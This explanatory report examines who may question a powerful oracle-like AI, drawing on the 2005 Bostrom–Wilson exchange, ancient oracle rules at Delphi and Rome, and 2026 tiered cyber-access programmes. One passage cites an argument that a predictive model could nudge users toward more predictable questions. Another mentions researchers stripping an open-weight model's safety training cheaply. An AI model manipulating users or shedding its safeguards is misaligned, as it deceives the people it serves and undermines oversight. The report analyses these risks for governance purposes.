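# Governing access to a powerful AI consulted as an oracle: who may ask, what must be published, and what may stay secret

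## What does it mean to consult an AI as an oracle?

An oracle AI is an AI system used to answer questions rather than to act in the world on its own. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, says the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name. When such a system can answer questions that no human expert can, someone has to decide who may question it, who may see the questions and answers, and who checks those decisions. The problem was hypothetical for about twenty years, until companies and governments began making these decisions in earnest in 2025 and 2026. They have not settled on common rules.

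### Answering and acting

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares the oracle with a "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a "sovereign", which pursues its objectives without waiting for anybody. Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 15*, gives the calculator as an example of an existing oracle, since it is superhuman at arithmetic and does nothing else. The design is attractive because a person stands between the answer and its consequences.

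The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "agent" for entities that act in the world, which means they have goals, perceive their environment, make decisions, take actions and learn from experience. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) distinguishes agents by their use of feedback. An agent takes an action, observes what changed and uses that to choose its next action, whereas a single call to a model takes in one question and returns one answer. Someone who asks a chatbot why a program keeps crashing and gets back an explanation has consulted an oracle. If the same person gives the same model access to the code and tells it to fix the crash, the model works as an agent, opening files, editing them, running the program and trying again.

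Today's frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time) both answer questions and take actions, and it can be hard to tell from the outside which they are doing. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) points out that a caller gets a response either way. To produce it, the system may have split the question into smaller ones, searched the web, or changed files and databases. So a company that vets every question still controls only part of what its model does. Question-and-answer tests also cover only part of it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) lists what they leave out, including tool use, memory and complex actions built up from simpler ones. A model that gives the right written answer about a dangerous situation may still act differently when it is in one.

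Some researchers would rather build the strict version. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would form hypotheses about the world and use them to compute the probability of each answer to a question. It would have no persistent goals and no way to act except by answering. This separation between answering and acting may not hold. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues argue that a question-answering model in a persistent world is already an agent whose actions are pieces of text, and that even if its only goal is accurate prediction, it has an incentive to nudge users toward questions with more predictable answers.

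In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised the simpler problem that someone could ask the oracle how to take over the world and get an answer that would work. The oracle would be functioning correctly, so better engineering would not help unless the engineers also decided whom it should refuse.

### The 2005 dispute

Nick Bostrom and Michael Wilson argued about access to an oracle in December 2005 on SL4, an email list for discussing superhuman AI and other far-reaching technologies. *Re: Passive AI* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes and answers a message from Wilson. Wilson thought an oracle would be much easier to build than the AI designs Yudkowsky was then proposing, but still "tremendously dangerous". Anyone who carries out a plan they get from an oracle lets it reshape the world through them. Wilson attributed to Bostrom a proposal to make an oracle generally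 available, or at least publicly known and open to experts, and called it "hopelessly naive". He expected that some fool would soon ask how to build a self-improving AI to serve his personal goals. He thought an oracle would probably reduce risk on balance if "sufficiently moral and cautious researchers" built and used it in secret.

Bostrom wrote that he had no settled opinion on whether an oracle was the best option. He said the right to ask "would obviously have to be limited", since a terrorist might ask for the best way to destroy the world, and that those who could ask would be very powerful. He saw different options for who should decide which questions to allow, and said it might be hard to make sure the best one prevailed. But he thought any group that built the first general AI would face the same difficulty, whether it was the Pentagon or the United Nations. He thought an oracle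 had the advantage of letting a wise asker find out what would happen if people did various things before anyone did them. An unwise asker might ask something dangerous, but would presumably otherwise have built a dangerous AI directly.

Wilson and Bostrom both wanted to restrict who could ask. Wilson also wanted to keep the oracle's existence secret from outsiders, which Bostrom did not discuss. Wilson's plan depends on the researchers being as moral and cautious as he stipulates, and if they were not, secrecy would keep outsiders from noticing. Bostrom's argument about unwise askers has aged badly because it assumes that anyone who can question an oracle could also build their own AI. That was reasonable when only a few research groups seemed likely to do either, but almost none of the many millions of people who can now question a frontier model could build one.

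### Five decisions

Wilson and Bostrom mostly argued about access as if it were a single switch. It is easier to think about as five decisions, which can go different ways:

1. Who may ask?
2. What may they ask?
3. Who sees the question?
4. Who sees the answer?
5. Who audits the rest, meaning refusals, exceptions, the developer's own use, and whatever the system did between question and answer?

Suppose a widely used file-transfer program has a flaw that lets an outsider read any file on the server. A bank, a health ministry and a spy agency each suspect the flaw and consult the same frontier model.

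A rule about who may ask would probably admit all of them, since each is an established institution with a lawful purpose. They differ in what they ask. The bank wants to know whether its own servers are vulnerable and how to close the hole. The ministry wants to know which hospitals to repair first. The agency wants to read files on a foreign government's server. But the bank and the agency need overlapping technical content, because the surest way for the bank to check its repair is to run a working attack against it, and the agency wants a working attack too. A filter that checks only the text of the query (the question or task, together with any material that comes with it) will tend to block both or allow both.

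The query itself is sensitive. The bank's includes a description of its network, the ministry's may include patient records, and the agency's reveals its target. If the company that runs the model keeps a query log (a record of who asked what, when, and what answer came back), its staff, a thief or a court may be able to read all of this. The bank may accept that under a contract. The agency probably won't, and will ask for an arrangement in which the company cannot see its queries. That protects the target but also prevents the company from seeing misuse.

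If the model confirms the flaw, the program's maker and everyone else who runs the program would benefit from knowing. The bank loses little by telling the maker. The ministry would like hospitals to find out before criminals do. The agency can't use the flaw to get in once its target installs a fix, so it has a reason to keep the flaw secret. The hospitals stay exposed as long as the agency says nothing.

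A financial regulator could audit the bank's use and a data-protection authority could audit the ministry's, but the agency needs an overseer whom the government trusts with secrets. None of these overseers has an obvious duty to inspect the company, whose engineers could have asked a better model the same question a month earlier. If the model tested the flaw by breaking into a live server, a record of only the question and the final answer might not show the break-in.

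### Weights, clearances and hazards

These decisions can be enforced only if someone controls access to the model. With served access, the model runs on computers that the company controls, and users send queries and receive answers over the internet. The company can check who is asking, refuse queries, keep a log and close accounts. But anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its responses, can run it privately with enough hardware, without sending any queries to the company. They can also train the model further to remove its refusals. The company cannot recall copies of the weights, so if it publishes them or they are stolen, it permanently loses control over queries to that model.

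An unreleased model, which its developer uses or tests internally but has not offered to outside users, raises the opposite difficulty. Access is controlled, but the developer both decides who may ask questions and asks them itself.

Governments also control access through classification, which formally restricts information to people with clearance and a need to know it. Clearance is an official finding that a person is fit to handle secrets up to a certain level. However high their clearance, a person has a need to know a particular item only if their work requires it. Under these rules, a question can be as secret as its answer. For example, the spy agency might classify the fact that it asked about the file-transfer program.

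Much of the reasoning behind this kind of secrecy fits the concept of an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) later defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classifies these hazards partly by what is disclosed. A data hazard involves specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard requires only a general idea, because a capable reader can work out the details, and sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible makes it likelier that someone will replicate it. An attention hazard requires no new information, because an adversary faces a long search among the known ways to do harm, and pointing out the most potent ones shortens it.

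In the example, working attack code is a data hazard, and the news that the file-transfer program has a serious hole is an idea hazard. A sudden run of queries about that program from a dozen banks could be an attention hazard even if no outsider saw the answers, which is a reason to guard the query log as closely as the answers. But Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which he calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom does not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, so calling an answer an information hazard does not settle whether to withhold it.

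### Questions that no expert could answer

By late 2026, consulting an AI as an oracle had become practical. In August, Claude (2026), a mathematics paper that lists Anthropic's AI model as its author, credited an Anthropic employee, Jarred Sumner, with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. The request concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function central to the study of prime numbers. The model did not settle the conjecture, but it produced a new theorem about the same function, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product of the request. Two of the company's mathematicians then studied the argument. This is a clear case of consulting an oracle, and it complicates any rule about what people may ask, because the model answered a different question from the one it was given.

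On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee and one of those two mathematicians, released a proof of the hypothesis itself. He had developed it with an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two Lean organisations certified it a day later in a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had the result late on 15 November, and then messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to check whether he could announce it, because the company was about to list its shares. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) counts the proof as the latest of hundreds of solutions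 to long-standing open problems that people have found with AI since September.

People disagree about how far this ability extends. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. According to the same article, the skill may not extend far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and code. Even that narrower ability raises concerns about access, because an AI skilled at code can find software flaws. Genewein and colleagues list among recent achievements AI runs that found, validated and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. Flaws of this type let someone with limited access to a machine gain administrator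 powers. A list of them is as useful to attackers as to defenders until the machines' owners install the repairs.

A gatekeeper's decision about who may use an AI capability matters only until others can afford the same capability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Restricting a capability therefore delays wider access, perhaps by several years if it now takes a billion dollars of computing and by much less if it is already cheap. Genewein and colleagues make an exception for adversarial situations such as cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders may both need the newest models. In those situations, someone must decide again who may ask with each new generation of models.

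## How did ancient states control the oracles they consulted?

Greek and Roman governments consulted oracles for centuries and made rules about most of the decisions this report covers. These oracles were priestesses, shrines or sets of verses through which people believed a god gave answers. Nobody has shown that any of them was accurate, so their history cannot settle how much access to a good oracle is worth, or whether a true answer does more good in public or in secret. The history is still useful because these governments acted on answers they could not check, and some of their difficulties came from that alone. Powerful askers wanted to go first, officials could withhold awkward answers, rulers feared what private people might be asking, and interested parties tried to bribe the oracles.

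### Who went first at Delphi

The most famous Greek oracle was the Pythia, a priestess who spoke for the god Apollo at Delphi in central Greece. By Scott's count in *Delphi* (2014), she took questions on only nine days a year, so the order of the queue mattered. The people of Delphi went first, followed by Greeks whose city or tribe belonged to the council that governed the sanctuary, then other Greeks, then everyone else. Lots settled the order within each group, but the city of Delphi could also grant a right called promanteia, which moved the holder to the front of their group. The island of Chios received it after giving the sanctuary a giant altar, and the Chians later carved a record of the grant on the altar, which the queue probably ran past. De Luca (2021) notes in *Decree of Delphi for the inhabitants of Chios* that this priority was only relative, because the Delphians still went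 first.

Individuals could hold the right too. Between 323 and 312 BC the Delphians gave it to Epiteles, an Athenian who had served as a temple official there, and to his descendants. The inscription, which the website Attalus translates as *Delphi honours Epiteles of Athens*, lists the right alongside privileged seats at the games.

States also gained priority by force. According to Plutarch (*Life of Pericles*, 21), the Spartans took the sanctuary from the neighbouring Phocians in the mid-fifth century BC and restored it to the Delphians, who gave them promanteia. The Spartans had this carved on the forehead of a bronze wolf in the sanctuary. The Athenian leader Pericles then marched in, put the Phocians back, obtained the same privilege for Athens and had it carved along the side of the same wolf. (Plutarch's translator takes promanteia to mean consulting on behalf of others, whereas Scott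 takes it to mean consulting before them.) The first clause of a truce between Athens and Sparta in 423 BC guaranteed that anyone who wished could use the sanctuary and the oracle without fraud or fear, which suited both powers because neither could count on holding Delphi.

Access also cost money. Under an agreement of 402 BC with Phaselis, a city in Asia Minor, an official inquiry at Delphi cost seven drachmas and two obols, and a private one four obols, an eleventh as much. Scott puts the private fee at about two days' pay for an Athenian juror, excluding travel. A visitor from elsewhere also needed a Delphian to accompany him, and no woman except the Pythia could enter the inner part of the temple. Petropoulou argues in *The Eparche Documents and the Early Oracle at Oropus* that consulting the oracle at Oropus, north of Athens, was free until the Oropians decreed an entrance fee in the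 early fourth century BC.

### Who kept the answer

An oracle's answer became a political document once it was brought home. Herodotus, in *Histories, 6.57*, reports that each of Sparta's two kings chose two officials, called Pythians, whom the state sent to consult Delphi. The kings kept the answers, but the Pythians also knew what was in them.

A king who wanted to hide or alter an answer therefore risked exposure by the other king and that king's Pythians. His own two Pythians were a weaker safeguard because he had picked them. *Divination, Royalty and Insecurity in Classical Sparta* discusses ancient accounts in which the Spartans appointed, controlled and deposed their kings by interpreting omens and oracles. So the kings, who kept the archive, had plenty of reason to tamper with answers that might justify removing them.

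Rome had stricter rules for the Sibylline Books, a collection of prophetic verses in Greek. A college of priests consulted them when the Senate ordered it, usually after an alarming event, and nobody could announce a verse to the people unless the Senate voted to allow it. There was a reasonable case for this restriction, since if the public took a verse as a divine instruction, whoever chose when to release it could force the government to act. But the restriction also let senators suppress a verse for their own reasons.

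In 56 BC this happened, or one politician feared that it would. Ptolemy XII had lost the throne of Egypt and was spending heavily in Rome to get it back. The historian Cassius Dio (*Roman History*, 39.14) describes a scandal over Romans who had taken Ptolemy's bribes and envoys who had been killed. The Senate summoned the envoys' leader to testify, but Ptolemy's money kept him out of the senate-house, and he was later murdered.

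After lightning struck a statue of Jupiter outside Rome, the Romans consulted the Sibylline Books. According to Cassius Dio (*Roman History* 39.15), they found a passage saying that if the king of Egypt asked for aid, they should not refuse him friendship, but they should not help him with a large force, or they would have "both toils and dangers". Amazed at how well this fitted their situation, the Romans rescinded everything they had decided about Ptolemy, the Egyptian king. It is impossible to say whether the passage was genuine. Outsiders could not look in the books, and there was a possible motive for forgery, since the verse blocked a military command that several ambitious men wanted.

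Word of the verse got out. Gaius Cato, a tribune (an official elected by the common people), feared it might still be suppressed. So before the Senate had acted, he brought the priests in front of a crowd, which grew more insistent the more they hesitated, and he made the priests recite it.

Cato's best defence is that Ptolemy's money had already kept one witness from the Senate, so the Senate's vote might never have come. But he was a politician with a side in the dispute, and if any tribune could do what he did, the rule would no longer stop politicians from releasing whichever verses helped them.

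After the verse was published, Rome's factions still disagreed about what to do and argued over what counted as a great force, which the verse left open. According to Cassius Dio's *Roman History, 39.16*, some senators wanted a commander named Spinther to restore Ptolemy without an army, while others wanted Pompey, Rome's most powerful general, to escort him home with two attendants. Ptolemy had heard about the oracle and asked for Pompey. Senators who feared that this would make Pompey stronger opposed it, using the excuse that he was busy with the corn supply. In 55 BC Aulus Gabinius, the governor of Syria, restored Ptolemy with an army. When opinion in Rome turned against Gabinius, his opponents won a decision to have the Sibyl's verses read, which Pompey resisted, according to *Roman History, 39.60*.

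### Private questions

The emperors also tried to control what private people asked. Cassius Dio reports in *Roman History* 56.25 that in AD 11 Augustus forbade seers to prophesy to anyone alone, or to prophesy about death even if other people were present. People could still ask about most other subjects as long as somebody else heard. Augustus probably banned prophecies about death because he was in his seventies, and anyone who asked when he would die might be preparing for his death or considering killing him. He also published the position of the stars at his own birth. Dio takes this as a sign of how little Augustus cared about such predictions in his own case, but it also meant that no astrologer could offer the emperor's horoscope as a secret.

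His successor Tiberius forbade anyone to consult soothsayers secretly and without witnesses, according to Suetonius's *The Life of Tiberius*. A witness served roughly the same purpose as a query log, since he could deter a dangerous question or report it later. Some modern methods do the opposite and hide a question even from the machine that answers it. The rule may have been aimed at conspirators, but it also took away the privacy of anyone with an ordinary worry about money or marriage. Suetonius presents it as evidence of Tiberius's fear, in a chapter that begins by calling him hated, so the account of his motives may not be fair.

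Tiberius went further and tried to do away with the oracles near Rome. He had the lots that people drew for answers at Praeneste sealed in a chest and brought to the city. Suetonius says that he could not find them in the chest until it was back in its temple, and that this frightened him into giving up. He had more success against the diviners themselves. Cassius Dio, in *Roman History, 57.15*, says that he executed foreign diviners and banished citizens who had gone on practising after an earlier ban, but spared those who obeyed. Yet Dio also records that Tiberius himself was always in the company of the astrologer Thrasyllus and used divination every day.

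### Bribing the priestess

None of these rules helped if someone had already corrupted the priestess. Herodotus tells two such stories, the first about the Alcmaeonids, an Athenian family exiled while the tyrant Hippias ruled Athens. The family had paid to rebuild Apollo's temple at Delphi. According to the Athenians, they then bribed the Pythia to tell every Spartan who came, on public or private business, to free Athens. The Spartans drove Hippias out in 510 BC. They were furious when they learned of the plot, because they had expelled their own friends and the Athenians had shown them no gratitude.

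In the second story, from about 491 BC, the Spartan king Cleomenes wanted to depose his fellow king, Demaratus, whose parentage was in dispute. The Spartans referred the question to Delphi. Cleomenes had won over Cobon, an influential Delphian, who persuaded the priestess Perialla to answer that Demaratus was not the previous king's son. Demaratus lost his throne. After the scheme was discovered, Cobon went into exile and Perialla lost her office.

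Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* reports a similar charge against Pleistoanax, an exiled Spartan king. His accusers said that he and his brother had bribed the priestess to tell the Spartans, whenever they consulted her, to bring home "the seed of the demigod" or else plough with a silver ploughshare. An ancient commentator took the ploughshare as a threat of famine prices. The Spartans brought Pleistoanax back in the twentieth year of his exile.

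These stories are stronger evidence that Greeks thought the Pythia could be bribed than that anyone bribed her. Thucydides was reporting an accusation, and Scott warns that ancient writers shaped stories about oracles to suit their narratives. He quotes Herbert Parke and Donald Wormell, who concluded in 1956 that practically no Delphic response was completely certain to be authentic. Even if they are untrue, two of the stories show why asking a corrupted source again provides no further evidence. The Spartans heard the same instruction on visit after visit and could easily have taken the repetition for confirmation.

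### The sealed jars

In the Athenian year 352/1 BC the citizens of Athens used a procedure that would have defeated a bribe of this kind. They wanted to know what to do with some farmland beside the sacred land of Demeter and her daughter Kore, near the border with Megara. They could lease it and spend the rent on a porch and repairs for the goddesses' temple at Eleusis, or they could leave it untilled. The decree survives on a marble slab from Eleusis. De Martinis (2017), in *Decreto concernente la terra sacra del santuario di Eleusi*, calls it the only official description of a consultation at Delphi. It laid down these steps:

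1. The secretary of the Council, which prepared the assembly's business, writes on two matching pieces of tin. One asks whether it is better for the Athenian people to lease the land, the other whether it is better to leave it to the goddesses.
2. In front of the people, a presiding official rolls up each piece, wraps it in wool and puts it in a bronze jar.
3. The treasurers of Athena bring a gold jar and a silver jar.
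4. The presiding official shakes the bronze jar and draws out the pieces one at a time. The first goes into the gold jar and the second into the silver, and he closes both.
5. Another official seals the jars with the public seal, and any Athenian who wishes may add a seal of their own.
6. The treasurers carry the jars up to the Acropolis.
7. The people choose three men, one from the Council and two from the citizens at large, to go to Delphi. They ask the god whether the Athenians should follow the writing in the gold jar or the writing in the silver one.
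8. When the three return, officials bring down the jars and read the god's answer and both pieces of tin to the people, who do what the chosen piece prescribes.

Someone could bribe the Pythia to name the gold jar, or the envoys could lie about her answer, but none of them would know which jar held the answer they wanted. The seals made it hard to swap the tin rolls while the envoys were away, and the public reading meant that no official could learn the result first and suppress it. The draw was a weak point, because a presiding official who could tell the two rolls apart by touch would know which jar held which and could send word to Delphi. He would, however, have had to tell them apart in front of the assembly.

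Scholars disagree about why the Athenians went to so much trouble. De Martinis cites one view that they deeply distrusted the Pythia and the Phocians, who then controlled Delphi. She also cites the historian Hugh Bowden, who stresses that the procedure made the assembled people the first to learn the answer, a motive compatible with distrust. It is also unclear whether this was the normal way to consult Delphi, because no other description survives for comparison.

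The procedure kept the Pythia from using anything she knew about the land or the quarrel with Megara, and from objecting that both options were bad. Unless Apollo could see into the jars, her answer was no better than a coin toss. An AI model that received only the question "gold or silver?" would do no better than chance, so hiding the options cannot protect a consultation whose value depends on the content of the question. The Athenians also used safeguards that did not depend on hiding the options from the oracle. They fixed the options before they asked, let anyone who distrusted the officials add a seal, and read out the question together with the answer.

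The Athenians also accepted an answer that cost them money. Philochorus and Androtion, two historians of Athens, record that the god said it was better not to farm the land, and that the Athenians consecrated it. Neither mentions the jars. Work on the porch had already begun, and De Martinis thinks it probably stopped for lack of funds, partly because the land would bring in no rent. The Athenians started work on it again in 336 BC.

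## How do AI companies decide who may ask?

Anyone with an account can get answers to most questions from a frontier model. AI companies give a few kinds of answer, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, only to people they have checked. This is called tiered access, where what the model will do for a user depends on who they are and what they need. The cybersecurity schemes are the most developed, because defenders often need the same answers that would help a criminal.

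Users in different tiers may be using the same model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Only vetted users can use Mythos, while the public can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas.

### Getting in and getting thrown out

Suppose a small penetration testing firm, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission to find weak points, wants Claude to write working attack code. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists what the firm must do.

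Anthropic first checks who is applying. The applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and the firm gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic then vets the firm and its purpose, asking it to describe its work and show that it does that work. A recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for finding a flaw is enough evidence, as is a recognised testing accreditation. A firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. It must also attest that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. None of this guarantees approval. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but is running late because of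 demand.

If the firm is approved, its administrator chooses up to 75 people, and Claude refuses them less often. It should still refuse to help them with extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. The firm needs a second approval to use Claude in work for clients. Under that approval, the firm's staff operate Claude and the clients see only finished results.

Anthropic monitors what these users do, and by default keeps Mythos data for 30 days for this purpose. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A firm it turns down can reapply after seven days.

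OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, works in much the same way. In late 2026 the two companies offered these tiers:

| Tier | Who may apply | What the model helps with | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | No default cap on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, attack tools, working exploits | 75 users |
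| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers | The highest-severity techniques | 25 users; Anthropic reviews each application with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, analysing malicious software, checking repairs | No models specialised for cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Authorised break-in tests, working exploits | The strongest specialised model needs separate approval |

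### Glasswing and Daybreak

OpenAI started first, with Trusted Access for Cyber. It launched the pilot in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI expanded the pilot in April to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and added a model that refused fewer security tasks.

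Anthropic began with a much shorter list of about 50 organisations. In April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave them a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in important software. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model*. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

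A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. A US export-control directive then interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October Anthropic had opened Mythos models to applicants through the verification programme, so security teams outside the 200 or so organisations in Glasswing could also apply.

OpenAI split Daybreak into Blue and Red on 10 August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often its models complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Red, completed 95.0%. Blue makes little difference on this test because it removes only the separate filters that screen requests, and the model itself still refuses. OpenAI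 trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. The test consists of attack-type requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work.

Blue users have since fallen behind Red users in access. According to OpenAI's November list of models, Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but the standard safeguards on GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra, OpenAI's strongest line. Only Red users get fewer refusals on those models, and individuals cannot apply for Red. OpenAI says it is working on extending Red's Astra access to Blue.

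Google has also restricted access to a frontier model. Only selected users could use Gemini 4 Carbon when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first overall in late October.

### Two theories of who should get what

These schemes follow a strategy called differential access, which means shaping access to AI so that defenders get more out of it than attackers. Its supporters argue that refusing everyone is dangerous too. Attackers may steal a strong model, build one, or wait for a freely available one, and defenders who never had access would then face them unprepared. The strategy has three settings, according to how dangerous the capability is:

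- **Promote access**, for lower-risk capabilities. Anyone may use them, and the developer may publish the weights or pay important defenders to adopt them.
- **Manage access**, for medium-risk capabilities. The developer checks identities and favours those whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers and security firms. Vetted researchers may write exploits while the developer monitors them.
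- **Deny by default**, for the highest-risk capabilities. A handful of defenders may use them under close supervision. At the extreme, only the developer and the government operate the model, and they run test attacks for everybody else as a service.

Some defenders should benefit even under the strictest setting. The developer chooses them by how much other people depend on them and how securely they can handle the tool. A water company, for example, may have many people depending on it but be poorly equipped to handle the tool securely. Glasswing in April was close to deny by default, and Anthropic's October programme looks more like managed access.

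Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, start from the AI system instead of the defender. They propose that the more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful a system is, the fewer people should have access to it and the more conditions they should meet. Tier 1 is for learning. Its systems are deliberately limited, people may use them anonymously, and developers may publish the weights. Tier 2 is for research and business, and its requirements for identity checks and usage records become stricter as capability rises. Tier 3 covers frontier systems, which only vetted organisations may use, and only for vetted purposes. All use is logged, and the weights can't be downloaded.

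An assessor rates each system on capability, autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier it receives on any of these, so a developer cannot get a dangerous model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. For example, a system that rates Tier 3 on autonomy and Tier 1 on everything else goes into Tier 3.

Taken literally, this proposal would close Fable 5.2 to the public, because it is a frontier model regardless of what its safeguards block. Anthropic is betting that blocking a few subjects makes the rest of the model safe to offer. Toh and Jain's argument is strongest against publishing weights. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of an open-weight model for under $200. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can repair a safeguard or cut off a user, so the argument for excluding the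 public altogether is weaker. Toh and Jain also want independent evaluation bodies, rather than the developers, to define the tiers.

### Defenders, attackers and thieves

Real askers can be hard to tell apart by their queries, like the bank and the spy agency that both wanted working attack code. One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. The request could come from someone testing the security of a client's laptop or from someone trying to rob its owner. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused, with or without Blue access.

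So the companies judge the asker, using evidence that shows skill more reliably than good intentions. A criminal can find a flaw and earn a CVE credit. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but the confirmation comes from the applicant. The best argument for vetting is that, even when the company can't tell what an applicant intends, it forces a would-be attacker to attach a real name and a real business to activity the company can watch. That probably deters most criminals, but it would do less against an intelligence service that can afford to run a plausible security firm for a year.

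Companies can also give people a model's results without letting them direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. Since August, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product have been able to use Mythos to scan their code and get a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot ask it for an exploit. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which security firms such as CrowdStrike and Accenture use the models on behalf of customers. This removes most of the dangerous output, but the list of flaws is still sensitive, so it matters that customers scan only code they own.

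Vetting also fails if a thief takes over an approved account. OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, and gave existing users until 1 October to get one. Anthropic's Defense Access users must replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, every seven days, and from 15 December they can't use long-lived keys at all. Red Team users must switch API keys off. These rules make it much harder to steal an account remotely, but they don't stop a dishonest employee, and Anthropic relies on the organisation's word that it follows several of them. The remaining safeguard is monitoring, which is harder when a customer is exempt from data retention. Anthropic is building a system that would run automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

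### The organisations left outside

Choosing partners by how many people depend on them favours large organisations in rich countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list of 14 countries in the June expansion. India is the only one that isn't rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Only a few Indian organisations got access, and Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) could not name them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) lists government partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, alongside the company's existing work with the US and Britain.

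The companies reply that repairing shared software protects everyone who runs it. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, a clinic in Kenya that uses the browser benefits, even if nobody in Kenya has access to Mythos. Both companies have also put money or staff into open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing it. OpenAI's Patch the Planet pays security researchers to help more than 30 projects, including the Python and Go programming languages.

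This is a good reply for shared software if the clinic installs the update promptly. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so slow updaters are in more danger than they used to be. The reply does not cover software that a ministry or hospital wrote for itself. Those organisations can apply for Defense Access, which has a two-day target for decisions, or buy a product from an approved security firm. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools.

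### Choosing partners and making money

The companies that choose the partners also sell to them. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology* suggested that Glasswing might be marketing. It noted that in 2019 OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, then released the full model by November. It also reported that once the free credits ran out, Glasswing partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

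The partner list gives some support to this suspicion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first partners, and all three sell access to Claude through their cloud services. But they run a large share of the world's computing, so a company with no commercial motive would probably have chosen them too. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the original price. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to profit from scarcity, though competition may have forced the price down.

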